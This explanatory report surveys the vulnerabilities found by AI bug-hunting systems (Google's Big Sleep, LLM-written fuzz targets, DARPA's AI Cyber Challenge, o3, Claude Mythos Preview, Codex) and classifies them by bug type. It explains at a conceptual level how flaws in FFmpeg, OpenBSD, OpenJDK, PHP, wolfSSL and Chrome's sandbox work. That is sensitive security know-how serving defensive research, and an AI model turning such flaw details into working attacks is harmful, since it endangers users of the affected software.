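In August 2025 Google announced a first batch of 20 vulnerabilities found by Big Sleep, and a public list to track them. They were in software such as the video toolkit FFmpeg, the image editor ImageMagick and the Redis database. According to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*, the agent found and reproduced every vulnerability by itself, but an expert checked each one before Google reported it. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reported that Google was withholding the details at first, as is usual before a fix is ready.

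By 31 October 2026, the tracker listed 87 Big Sleep reports, of which 82 had led to fixes (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*). That 94% fix rate is almost the same as the 93% for Project Zero's reports from 2019 to 2021, which came from human researchers. Programmes that send maintainers AI findings or fuzzer crashes in bulk got only 5% to 26% of their reports fixed. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes differ in targets, severity and age, so the way of reporting may not explain the gap. Still, Big Sleep's fix rate is good evidence that maintainers accepted its bugs as real and knew how to repair them.

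The bug classes have to come mostly from separate CVE records and advisories, some of which are vague. The table covers the ten findings for which these sources specify a class and link the bug to Big Sleep.

| Bug class | Findings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow or underflow | SQLite (2024), two in FFmpeg, one in WebKit | 4 |
| Integer overflow leading to out-of-bounds access | SQLite (2025), QuickJS | 2 |
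| Out-of-bounds read | QuickJS, ImageMagick | 2 |
| Use of memory after its release | WebKit | 1 |
| Type confusion | QuickJS | 1 |

One of the FFmpeg bugs is the same kind as the user-name bug. FFmpeg reserves a buffer based on the width and height given in a video frame, but doesn't then check that the decoded frame fits, according to CIRCL's record, which is categorized as an out-of-bounds write. In the other, even smaller bug, FFmpeg writes two bytes starting at the last valid position in a buffer, so the second lands just past the end (CIRCL, 2025). According to *CVE-2025-55004*, ImageMagick reads too far in memory while enlarging certain images and may copy what it reads into the resulting picture.

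Three of the ten bugs were in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. GCVE (2025) describes one in which the engine calculates too small a size for a very large number, then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. GCVE (2025) also credits Big Sleep with another, an out-of-bounds read in the same part of the engine.

The third QuickJS bug is the most intricate in the table. It is a *type confusion*, which means that the program treats one kind of data as another. When QuickJS adds a value to a string, it first checks that the left-hand value is a string. It then converts the right-hand value, which can run script code that changes the left-hand value. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-62494 Detail*, the check is out of date by the time QuickJS joins the two. Finding this bug takes some understanding of the order of events, so it demonstrates reasoning better than finding a missing length check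 does. But programs have long had bugs in which a value changes between being checked and being used, and the usual remedy, also old, is to check again or prevent the change.

Apple credited Big Sleep with five flaws in WebKit, the engine inside the Safari browser. Only two are described specifically enough to include in the table. Paganini (2025), in *Google Big Sleep found five vulnerabilities in Safari*, lists one as a use of released memory. The Hacker News (2025) lists another as a buffer overflow, which Apple fixed with better bounds checking. Apple described the rest mainly by their effects. For one, it said only that a malicious web page might crash the browser and that it had improved "state management". A description like that doesn't rule out an unfamiliar cause, although nothing suggests there is one.

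Several other findings would probably add to the count without adding a new kind of bug. Four more QuickJS records appeared on the same day as the three in the table. Two involve freed memory, one is an out-of-bounds read, and one is labelled an integer underflow. A 2025 Chrome update, for which Google credited Big Sleep among others, fixed an out-of-bounds write in a graphics component, according to Digital Watch's *Google patches critical Chrome bugs enabling code execution*.

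These ten findings are a small part of Big Sleep's output and aren't a random sample. The affected programs are mostly written in C or C++ and process complicated files or scripts from untrusted sources, so memory corruption is to be expected. Some of the code is also obscure, and an ordinary mistake can survive for a very long time in code that hardly anyone runs. Rudra (2025) reports in *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* that FFmpeg's maintainers complained in November 2025 after Google's AI tool reported a flaw in code for a 1995 video game.

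### Language models that write fuzzing targets

Google has also used language models to extend fuzzing. To test a software library, a fuzzer needs a *fuzz target*, a short program that passes the fuzzer's generated inputs to a particular function. If nobody writes one for the function that copies the shop's user names, the fuzzer may never run that function and so miss the overflow.

In August 2023 Google's OSS-Fuzz team began using a model to draft these targets and correct them when they failed to compile. By November 2024 the model could also run a target, fix obvious faults in it, and find the causes of crashes. Google reported that the resulting targets reached more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects. In one project, coverage rose from 77 lines to 5,434.

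This uncovered 26 new vulnerabilities, compared with the more than 11,000 that OSS-Fuzz had helped fix in eight years. The most important was CVE-2024-9143 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet depends on. Google thinks the flaw had probably been there for two decades, and that the existing human-written targets could not have exposed it. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) classifies it and Big Sleep's SQLite finds as memory flaws, which make up most documented AI discoveries.

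The OpenSSL flaw doesn't count as new to automation, despite its age and Google's remark about the existing targets, because that step on the scale is about bug classes and fuzzers had been finding memory flaws for years. OpenSSL lacked a fuzzing target that exercised the right code in the right way, which a programmer could have written if they had thought of it. The model did useful work by writing one, but an ordinary fuzzer detected the flaw.

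The benefit extends to code that people had already fuzzed. In cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, people had already written a target for one function, and a model-written target found a new vulnerability in that same function. Running a line of code, even many times, doesn't test it under every setting and in every state, so more varied targets help even where coverage looks good. Without an oracle, though, even a perfect target for the shop's invoice page would report nothing.

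Lbath and colleagues similarly class the writing of fuzz targets as a single step in a process that people designed, and Big Sleep as one of the first agents that could plan and run a whole search. By that measure, Big Sleep was the bigger advance in AI. But both projects found the same broad kind of bug, probably in part because both relied on tests that detect memory errors.

### Chrome in 2026

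In 2025 Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. By 2026 Google had made the agent part of Chrome's routine development. It now runs every 24 hours on proposed changes, together with CodeMender, a Google agent that writes patches. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that the pair stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users in May 2026. Google promises to disclose every security bug that reaches Chrome's stable version, but the promise doesn't cover bugs stopped earlier. As Big Sleep catches more of its bugs before that point, the public record will probably contain less information about what kinds they are.

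Google still uses fuzzing alongside Big Sleep, and models help extend the fuzzers' coverage. Chrome's security team says fuzzing is still especially good at finding bugs that come from interactions between distant parts of the code, or from combinations of seemingly unrelated operations. A fuzzer can try, by chance, a combination that no reader of the code would think of. Its strength here is still a little surprising, since a system that can reason about the whole program might seem better suited to finding such bugs.

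The clearest example of a bug other than memory corruption came from a separate harness that the Chrome team built around Gemini in early 2026. Chrome runs the process that displays web pages in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment meant to keep an attacker who hijacks that process from reaching the user's files. The harness found that a hijacked process could trick the main browser into reading local files for it. The flaw had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. SecurityWeek lists it as CVE-2026-3545, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

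From Google's description, this looks like a logic flaw, because the browser carried out a request that it should have rejected. The find is valuable, but it is a new instance on the scale because security researchers have long known the general problem. They call it the *confused deputy*, in which a program with more authority misuses it on behalf of one with less.

The team has since improved the harness in a way that should help with such flaws. Chrome's developers now write files that set out which parts of the browser may trust which others, and a separate critic agent checks these files. They supply some of the rules whose absence makes flaws like the one in the shop's invoice page so hard to confirm, though people still have to write them. The models also read the source code without running it, so they can identify a possible bug without a crash.

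## What did the DARPA AI Cyber Challenge test and find?

Google's tracker lists the bugs that Big Sleep found but not the ones it missed. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 that fills part of this gap, because the organisers planted most of the bugs and knew how many they had planted. In the 2025 final, seven AI systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws. All 63 were of known kinds, so the result measures how well such systems find familiar bugs. The systems also found real flaws, which are better evidence about novelty, but nothing in the published records of those flaws points to a new class.

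For the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), each team built a *cyber reasoning system*, which finds and repairs vulnerabilities by itself. Trail of Bits (2025), the security firm that came second, says the rules prohibited human interaction. A semifinal in 2024 reduced 42 teams to seven. The final ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models.

The most detailed account of the final is *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the organisers' database and the code of all seven systems. Some of these researchers organised the contest and others were on the winning team, so they know it well but also have a stake in it.

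### The planted flaws

The organisers copied real open-source projects, such as the download tool curl and the Java library PDFBox, and inserted vulnerabilities into the copies. They wrote most of these by hand, inspired by n-days (vulnerabilities already publicly known), but didn't reuse the old bugs because a language model might have seen them in training. A few of the 63 vulnerabilities were real zero-days that the organisers had found while preparing the contest or taken from unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

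Sixteen of the 48 scored challenges required systems to search a whole program. In the other 32, systems received a set of recent changes and had to find what was wrong with them, much as in Big Sleep's variant analysis. Eight challenges had no planted flaw and were used only to look for real ones.

Zhang, Park and colleagues list the CWE labels of every planted flaw, 34 different labels in all. Many flaws have several labels, so the table below counts each flaw once, under its main cause or effect.

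| Language | Kind of flaw | Planted |
|---|---|---|
| C | Writing outside a buffer or to an address of the attacker's choice | 18 |
| C | Reading outside a buffer | 9 |
| C | Following a null pointer (an address of zero) | 4 |
| C | Using memory after its release, or releasing it twice | 4 |
| C | Treating input as a template for formatting text | 2 |
| C | Integer overflow, unset variable or unchecked array position | 3 |
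| Java | Using up time or memory | 11 |
| Java | Path traversal | 4 |
| Java | Injecting commands or expressions | 3 |
| Java | Making the program fetch a resource for the attacker | 3 |
| Java | Shutting down or crashing the Java system | 2 |

Java checks memory accesses automatically, so its half of the table looks very different. In a *path traversal*, for example, an archive contains a file name that points outside the folder where the program should unpack it. One flaw in the Java logging library Log4j was an expression injection, the same kind of bug as Log4Shell, which caused a worldwide emergency in 2021.

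Some of the planted flaws were not very varied or realistic. Five of the C flaws repeat one mistake at different lines of a single function. Three others were deliberate backdoors that the organisers had marked with the word "flag", so the repair was simply to delete them. Some labels may also be wrong. One Java flaw is labelled a stack-based buffer overflow, but Zhang, Park and colleagues describe it as a text-matching pattern that takes far too long to run.

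### Proofs and points

To prove a flaw, a system had to submit an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave when fed to one of the organisers' fuzz targets. AddressSanitizer and similar tools reported memory errors in C.

For Java, the alarms came from Jazzer, a fuzzer that watches for certain dangerous actions. Team Atlanta's *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3* links to an example in which an attacker can choose which component a program loads. Jazzer reports this flaw only if the program tries to load a component with a specific name chosen in advance by Jazzer's designers. If an input gets one letter of that name wrong, Jazzer doesn't report the flaw, even though it is real.

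A proof earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Systems could also earn up to 1 point for judging whether a static analyser's alert was correct. Linking findings about the same flaw earned up to 7 points, but a wrong link turned the reward into a penalty. The points for proofs, patches and alerts fell steadily to half their value by the deadline. For proofs and patches, the deadline was 12 hours after the start of a whole-program challenge, or 6 hours for one based on changes.

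The organisers then multiplied the score for each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. A system that was right 90% of the time lost almost none of its score, one that was right half the time lost 6%, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%. Theori, a security company, still lost 16.3 points in total for inaccuracy, enough to drop it from second place to third.

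If one of the programs had contained the shop's user-name overflow, a system that immediately submitted a correct patch and a 30-letter name as proof of the bug would have earned 8 points, plus 4 for linking the two.

### From 37% to 86%

The semifinal used five projects, including SQLite and the Linux kernel. DARPA (2024) reported that nearly 40 systems together found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists 59 challenges for that round, which gives a discovery rate of 37%.

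In the final, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 flaws (86%) and patched 43, or 80% of those they found. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the patching rate as 68% of the flaws identified, but 68% is the share of all 63 flaws.

The rise from 37% to 86% overstates how much the technology improved in a year. The final used different projects, and the organisers let teams run their systems on their own cloud machines instead of in a tightly restricted environment. The 54 is also a total across all teams, while the winner, Team Atlanta, submitted 43 accurate proofs, some of them for real flaws. Several systems stopped working partway through, so a low score may be due more to a software failure than to an inability to find bugs.

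The nine flaws that nobody found were no more unusual than the rest. Two were null-pointer bugs in curl, a very common kind. To reach them, a system had to encrypt or scramble its input correctly, and the language models kept getting the calculation wrong. Some of the others were among six planted flaws that could be reached through a single fuzz target for PDFBox. The easiest of the six made the program hang before it could reach the harder ones.

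### Fuzzers and language models

All seven finalists ran fuzzers. Five also had language-model agents that read the code, picked out likely bugs and wrote inputs to trigger them. The other two, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse, relied on fuzzing to find inputs that triggered bugs, and used language models for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. According to DARPA's presentation, the teams spent $359,000 in the final round, $82,000 of it on language models.

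Researchers usually cannot tell which method found a particular flaw, because the logs are incomplete and the methods helped one another. For instance, an agent's failed input could become a fuzzer's starting point. Zhang, Park and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary parallel fuzzer on the planted flaws afterwards, with 16 processor cores per fuzz target for up to six hours, and repeated this three times. They used only targets known to lead to a flaw, an advantage the contest systems lacked.

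The fuzzer found 34 of the 63 flaws (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The contest systems found 54, including 22 that the fuzzer missed (8 in C and 14 in Java). The plain fuzzer also found the other 32. The organisers had made many of the C flaws easy to fuzz in order to test patching, which probably raised that share.

The scores for proofs show a similar split between the languages. In C, 42-b3yond-6ug's fuzzing-centred system earned 49.1 points, close behind Team Atlanta's 52.6 and well ahead of everyone else. In Java, Theori, whose system was built around language-model agents, scored highest.

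Zhang, Park and colleagues credit language models with most of the 22 extra finds. FuzzingBrain, a system from a mostly academic team, supports this, because it added only language models to parallel fuzzing and found several flaws that the plain fuzzer missed. Fifteen of the 22 were in challenges based on code changes, where a model could read the new code and work out what input would reach the mistake. In other cases the model had to produce a valid file in a complicated format or predict how the program would convert unusual characters.

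The contest systems found all four path traversals, which the plain fuzzer had missed. Path traversal is therefore the contest's best candidate for a class of bug that is new to automation, but it is a weak candidate. The organisers' tools could already detect a path traversal when it happened, so the hard part was constructing an input to trigger it. A specialised fuzzer might also have done better, as with Big Sleep's first SQLite bug, and Team Atlanta had built one for Java that steers towards functions an attacker could misuse.

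Much of the language models' own search also started from known classes of bug. Several teams gave their agents CWE descriptions or lists of functions that often lead to vulnerabilities.

### Real flaws along the way

In the semifinal, Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found the only real bug, which was in SQLite's text-search feature. Some settings for this feature come in pairs, a name followed by a value. If a user leaves out the last value, SQLite still reads the place where it would be, one past the end of the list. That place is still inside memory that SQLite has reserved and filled with zeros, so the program uses zero as an address and crashes when it tries to read from there.

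Team Atlanta traces this bug to a missing check that the settings are paired, though people usually call it a null-pointer bug, after the crash it causes. Two similar functions in the same file already had that check. The bug is therefore a new instance of a familiar kind, and the team concedes that human researchers might consider it trivial. It was still a real mistake in heavily tested software, and Atlantis wrote a working patch for it in about 15 minutes.

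Counts of the real flaws from the final vary. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues list 25, and Woeste says in *Hack to the Future* that engineers later reproduced 27. Woeste, who works for OSTIF, which helped report the bugs to maintainers, adds that some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. For example, the Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for office documents, warns users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a file, so a document that merely causes an exception doesn't count as a security problem.

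The list of 25 gives what the testing tools reported for each flaw:

- **C (10 flaws):** four integer overflows, two buffer overflows, one memory leak, and three crashes or forced stops with no further description.
- **Java (15 flaws):** eight cases of running out of stack space, six of running out of memory, and one missing component.

Most of these descriptions give only the bug's effect, so the cause could still be unusual. But a Java program typically runs out of stack space because a function keeps calling itself, and runs out of memory because it uses a size given in a file without checking it, and both of these mistakes are old. The three unexplained C crashes are slightly more likely to have an unfamiliar cause.

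### After the final

FuzzingBrain's developers next used their system to test other open-source software. By February 2026 they had reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. A language model wrote the fuzz targets, and an ordinary fuzzer with AddressSanitizer then tested each program, typically for more than 20 hours.

FuzzingBrain publishes a breakdown of the flaws by type, with categories that add up to 61. Buffer and stack overflows, null pointers, memory leaks and out-of-bounds reads account for 25. Another 13 fall into named groups such as path traversals and *decompression bombs*, small files that expand to an enormous size. The remaining 23 are under "other", which covers at least 13 types. Ordinary memory errors are therefore the largest group, but the breakdown doesn't show that they are a majority.

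Two of the individual entries look like logic flaws. In one, curl could reuse a connection when it should not have, allowing an authentication bypass. In the other, a login page in the printing system CUPS could redirect a visitor to another site. Both are well-known types of bug. Two of the CUPS entries involve functions whose names begin with "fuzz", so those mistakes may have been in testing code.

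Other finalists also kept looking for bugs. Chin, Kim and colleagues adapted Atlantis, Team Atlanta's system, to run outside the contest's cloud and reported 10 previously unknown bugs in eight projects. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found a total of 25 bugs in 16 projects with the same software, and that 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 in the Linux kernel and related components and 10 elsewhere.

DARPA also offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in important software. When the offer ended in March 2026, they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive, which doesn't break the vulnerabilities down by type. Michael Brown of Trail of Bits told the publication that AI had been particularly useful for logic bugs. The contest itself is poor evidence for this because its rules left little room for such bugs.

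### Little room for a new class

A system that found a new class of bug during the contest would have struggled to score points for it. The organisers modelled the planted flaws on past bugs, so a new class could only have come from a real flaw, and real flaws scored no points in the semifinal.

Real flaws seem to have earned points in the final, not just planted ones. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain*, the FuzzingBrain team's technical report, counts 22 planted flaws and six real ones among the team's finds. The planted flaws could have earned at most 44 points for proofs, but the team received 52.3. A real flaw still had to be reachable from an existing fuzz target and trigger a check that somebody had already designed.

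The shop's invoice flaw would have failed this test because it sets off no alarm. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams, plus their own, and counted it as inaccurate if it stopped none of them. Since nobody could have proved the invoice flaw, a system that patched it would have lost points even if the patch worked.

A new class of bug with a familiar effect, such as a write outside a buffer, could have earned points, but it would probably appear in the published list as a buffer overflow.

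To plant a new class of bug, the organisers would first have to discover one and keep it secret. They could instead choose a class that researchers first described after the models' training data ended. A system that found such a bug without any hint of its class would show that it could work out an unfamiliar cause, which AIxCC did not require.

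## What kinds of bug have frontier models found since 2025?

Outside contests, the best-documented bugs found by *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, are mostly familiar mistakes: missing range checks, numbers too large for the space reserved for them, and memory used after its release. Developers left these bugs in by accident, and several had survived for more than 15 years in important software. The best candidate for something beyond these familiar mistakes is a login bypass that criminals apparently found with AI, because automated tools have rarely been able to recognise that kind of flaw.

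### A logoff bug in the Linux kernel

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) describes finding a flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model. Heelan used no harness and gave o3 no tools, so it could read the code he sent but not run it.

The flaw is in ksmbd, a part of the kernel that shares files over a network. A client logs in to open a session, and a second connection can then join it. Both connections use the same record of who the user is. When one connection logs off, ksmbd waits for that connection's requests to finish, then frees the memory that holds the record. It doesn't wait for the other connection, which may still be reading the record.

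This is a *use-after-free*, a bug in which a program uses memory it has already released. A standard fix is to count how many parts of the program are using a record and release it only when the count reaches zero. Ksmbd already kept such a count for the session but not for the user record inside it. The bug is therefore a new instance on the four-step scale.

Heelan gave o3 a lot of help by choosing the program, selecting the code and telling it to look for use-after-free bugs. He had already found a similar bug by hand in ksmbd's login code and was using it to test models. When he supplied about 3,300 lines of code, o3 found the known bug in 8 of 100 runs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never did. He then supplied about 12,000 lines, which covered all of ksmbd's commands. o3 found the known bug in only 1 of 100 runs, but another of its reports described the logoff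 bug. Heelan estimates about one real finding for every 50 false ones.

Heelan had asked for this class of bug and supplied closely related code, so it is not surprising that the new bug resembled the one in the test, as a reader commented under the post. But some of o3's reports on the login bug also pointed out a flaw he had missed in his proposed fix, which was to erase the record's address immediately after releasing the record. The logoff code already did this and was still vulnerable, because another connection could use the record in the short gap between the two steps. Others of o3's reports repeated his mistake.

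Heelan knew of no earlier public discussion of a language model finding this sort of flaw, which depends on how several connections share data. But it wasn't new to automation, since the Linux kernel has for years had automatic detectors for the use of released memory and for badly timed access to shared data.

### Range errors that lasted for decades

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced eleven months later, needed much less direction. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the vulnerabilities without human steering. People still chose which programs it examined and supplied the harness.

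The oldest bug that Carlini and colleagues describe had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. In 1998 OpenBSD's developers added a feature that lets a computer receiving network data report which ranges have arrived, so that the sender resends only the missing parts. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. When a new report shows that a gap has been filled, OpenBSD removes it from the list, and when a report shows another gap further on, it adds that gap to the end.

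The crash depended on two mistakes. OpenBSD checked that the end of each reported range was plausible, but it didn't check the start. This was usually harmless by itself. OpenBSD also compared two positions by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result, which works only if the positions are reasonably close together. If the start of a range was far enough away, the subtraction overflowed, and OpenBSD treated the same position as both before the gap and after all the data received so far. It then deleted the only gap in the list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted one, and crashed when it wrote to address zero.

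The bug is a new instance of familiar mistakes: a missing range check, an integer overflow and a null pointer. Checking the start of the range would have prevented the crash, but it took careful reasoning to see how two apparently harmless mistakes could combine. Reviewers had missed the bug for 27 years, though Carlini and colleagues don't say whether anyone had fuzzed this code. Their thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run that would be.

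The second case, in which fuzzing is central, is a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the video toolkit in which Big Sleep had found two small overflows. The H.264 video format divides each frame into *slices*, and each slice into small squares of pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a square, it sometimes uses the neighbouring square, but only if both are in the same slice, so it keeps a table of each square's slice.

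Each entry in the table can hold numbers up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses 65,535 to mark squares that belong to no slice. But the counter that numbers the slices can go higher, so if a frame has enough slices, one of them gets the same number as the marker. FFmpeg then treats a square that doesn't exist as a real neighbour and writes outside its memory.

Big Sleep's first SQLite bug was similar, because SQLite used −1 as a special marker and one function treated it as an ordinary column number. FFmpeg's marker also starts as −1, which becomes 65,535 when the program stores it as an unsigned 16-bit number. The usual fixes are to limit the counter or choose a marker that no real slice can have, so the FFmpeg bug is another new instance of a familiar kind. It isn't very dangerous, because an attacker could write only a few bytes out of bounds, and Carlini and colleagues think a working exploit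 would be difficult to build.

The marker dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Every fuzzer and human reviewer since then had missed it. Carlini and colleagues take this as a sign of a "qualitative difference" between advanced language models and earlier methods. The evidence is better than for most old bugs, because people had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and AddressSanitizer could have reported the bad write. But fuzzers were at a disadvantage here, because real video uses only a handful of slices per frame, and a fuzzer that favors inputs that reach new lines of code would not favor a frame with 10,000 slices over one with ten. The bug is a write outside a buffer, a class that fuzzers have found for decades.

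Mythos Preview also found a much simpler bug in the file server of FreeBSD, another operating system. The server copied data from a network packet into a space with 96 bytes left, after checking only that the data was no longer than 400 bytes. This is the same kind of bug as the shop's user-name bug, except that the code checks the length against the wrong limit. It had been there for 17 years. Carlini and colleagues suggest that models can search files that people skip because they assume someone has already checked them. That would explain why the bug went unnoticed better than any unusual feature of the bug would.

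### Memory errors in memory-safe languages

Memory-safe programming languages prevent most memory errors by checking how programs use memory, either before or while they run. Switching to one is a well-known remedy for buffer overflows. Two of the finds are surprising because they are memory errors in software that was supposed to have this protection.

Mythos Preview found a bug in a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that lets several virtual computers share a physical machine and keeps them apart. Cloud companies depend on such programs to separate customers who don't trust one another. Carlini and colleagues didn't name the program because the bug had no patch yet, but they call it memory-safe, apparently meaning that it is written in Rust.

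Rust lets programmers mark part of a program as "unsafe" and work directly with memory addresses there. A virtual machine monitor can't avoid such operations, because it has to control hardware. The mistake was in one of these operations and let a malicious virtual machine write outside a buffer in the monitor's own memory. An attacker could easily use this to crash the monitor, but Mythos Preview failed to produce an exploit that did more.

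The Java bug had more serious consequences. *Java4Shell* (2026), by the security research firm Calif, describes a flaw in OpenJDK, the most popular version of the software that runs Java programs. The flaw is in the decoder for Base64, a common way of writing binary data as text. OpenJDK's developers had written part of the decoder by hand in assembly, the low-level language of processor instructions, to make it faster on certain processors.

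This code mishandles the last few characters of some malformed inputs. In one case OpenJDK reserves 50 bytes for the result, calculates a negative length for the final piece, and writes a full block of 64 bytes, 62 of them past the end of the reserved space. Java then rejects the input, but the program may already have overwritten neighbouring data. Calif showed that attackers could use this to take control of several widely used server programs without a password, and rated the flaw 9.2 out of 10.

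*A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Quang Luong, a researcher at Calif, found the flaw in about an hour with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The computing cost was under $200. Luong already had experience with this kind of software from studying Android's equivalent runtime while developing a phone exploit. Calif describes the work as a partnership in which AI supplies the "horsepower" and the researchers supply the context. The flaw was present in versions of OpenJDK 17, first released in 2021, so it had probably survived for about five years.

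Calif doesn't say which tools missed the flaw, but ordinary testing could easily have missed it. The faulty code runs only on processors with a feature called AVX-512, so a fuzzer on any other machine would never reach it. AddressSanitizer would probably not have helped much either, because the compiler adds its checks only to code it compiles, and these instructions were written by hand. On a processor with AVX-512, though, a fuzzer would have had a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. Otto reports that the memory damage usually crashes the program unless an attacker has carefully arranged the surrounding memory.

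These two bugs don't pass the remedy test for a new class. The developers had adopted a well-known remedy, a memory-safe language, but it didn't cover the code that contained the mistakes. Rust leaves some safety checks to the programmer in unsafe code, and Java's automatic checks don't apply to hand-written assembly. An ordinary length check would have prevented the bad write in the Java decoder. Spectre was different because the vulnerable code already contained a bounds check, which the processor ran past.

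The two bugs are therefore new instances of a familiar class of bug, in places where people might not have expected it. This still matters to defenders, because anyone who tested real Java software only for the kinds of flaw that DARPA's organisers planted in Java programs would have missed Calif's find.

### The two PHP flaws

Calif had already helped find two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. PHP's developers fixed both flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, on 21 October 2026. Both are memory errors, although their causes are less obvious than a missing length check.

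PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. Before the fix, a request that reached the limit made PHP jump straight out of whatever function had asked for more memory. Daubois (2026) explains in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that the function might have been halfway through building a data structure that other code could already reach. PHP's clean-up code would then corrupt memory by treating the unfinished structure as complete.

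The second flaw is a use-after-free, like Heelan's Linux bug. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a fatal error at the wrong moment could leave PHP holding the address of memory that belonged to an earlier request. By the time another request used the address, PHP had released the memory.

The first flaw is better classed as a memory error than as a logic flaw, because it corrupts memory, whereas the shop's invoice page reads its memory correctly but shows the invoice to the wrong person. PHP's developers did wrongly assume that it was safe to abandon a function at any point, but most memory errors begin with a wrong assumption of some kind.

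#### How much was already known

The first PHP flaw was also less of a discovery than the others. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities* (2026) traces its history to 2004, when Stefan Esser, who now works with Calif, found the first remote vulnerability involving PHP's memory limit. In 2020 someone reported that PHP failed to clean up temporary files after running out of memory, but the report got little attention. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs of this flaw while fixing a problem found in an outside audit.

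Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, writes that officials took no action at that point, but the PHP Foundation says developers tried several fixes and could not agree on one. Some would have broken existing software or required changes to many outside extensions. Nobody had found a practical way to exploit the flaw, so other problems seemed more urgent, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled.

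Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026, as part of an OpenAI programme, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another method of attack on 24 August. AI therefore helped show that a suspected weakness was a critical vulnerability, rather than finding an unknown mistake.

Human knowledge seems to have helped a great deal. Calif hadn't expected to find anything critical, because other groups had already audited PHP extensively with AI. It attributes its quick success to asking questions based on Esser's earlier findings. The PHP Foundation had arranged a scan with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it credits the later reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz with revealing the flaw's full impact. OpenAI's report is a reason not to give Esser's work all the credit, unless OpenAI's researchers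 also drew on that work.

#### Whether the two form a new class

Bergmann (2026) argues in *The wrong crash* that the two PHP flaws belong to a single class that PHP's existing tests could not detect. PHP's fuzzing set-up ran one request and then stopped, but an old address does no harm until a second request uses it. The tests with AddressSanitizer used a version of PHP's memory system that didn't release leftover memory after a normal request, so there was no use of released memory for AddressSanitizer to report.

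Bergmann therefore wrote a rule that a program could check. The rule was that, at the end of a request, nothing left in memory may contain an address inside the memory that PHP has just released. On the known flaws, the check distinguished the vulnerable versions of PHP from the fixed ones. About two weeks after the October release, it also helped him find a third flaw, a use-after-free in the code that stores time-zone data, which also had a severity score of 9.2.

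It is reasonable to call this a class within PHP, but it isn't a new class on the four-step scale. Bergmann himself files the third flaw under MITRE's existing entry for use-after-free. The danger of stopping halfway when memory runs out was familiar too. Daubois points out that C++ programs have the same risk, while the standard versions of Go and Rust avoid it by shutting the program down. PHP's developers chose to let the function finish before stopping the request.

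Fuzzers and sanitizers could already find use-after-free bugs in programs where people had set the tools up suitably, so the blind spots in PHP's tests don't make the flaws new to automation either. But the first flaw doesn't fit the scale neatly. The simple fix is to finish a data structure before letting other code use it, but that would have had to work in every function that requested memory. PHP's developers instead changed the memory system itself, and their fix affected 390 files.

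### Mistakes in cryptography libraries

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found weaknesses in several of the most popular cryptography libraries, which programs use to encrypt data and check identities. Some of these weaknesses let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt private communications. The mistakes were in the code, not in the underlying algorithms. They count as logic flaws because a program can run normally and still accept a forgery.

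One was in wolfSSL's code for checking a type of *digital signature*, which is supposed to prove who sent a message. The signature contains two numbers, and the code must first check that both are in the permitted range. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), wolfSSL never did this. Certain meaningless values could pass the final comparison, so an attacker could forge a signature without the signer's secret key.

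The fix for the wolfSSL flaw is a range check that such signatures have always needed. Java had a very similar flaw in 2022, in a related type of signature, so the wolfSSL flaw is a new instance of a familiar kind of bug. It also shows that memory errors and logic flaws can have almost the same cause, since a missing range check caused OpenBSD to crash and wolfSSL to accept a forgery.

The flaw in another library, Botan, depended on a function with a misleading name. A *certificate* links a name, such as a website's, to the cryptographic key that proves its identity. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), Botan's `certificate_known` function checked only whether a store of trusted certificates contained one with the same name as the certificate being checked and the same key identifier, if it had one. The function's name suggested that it looked for the certificate itself.

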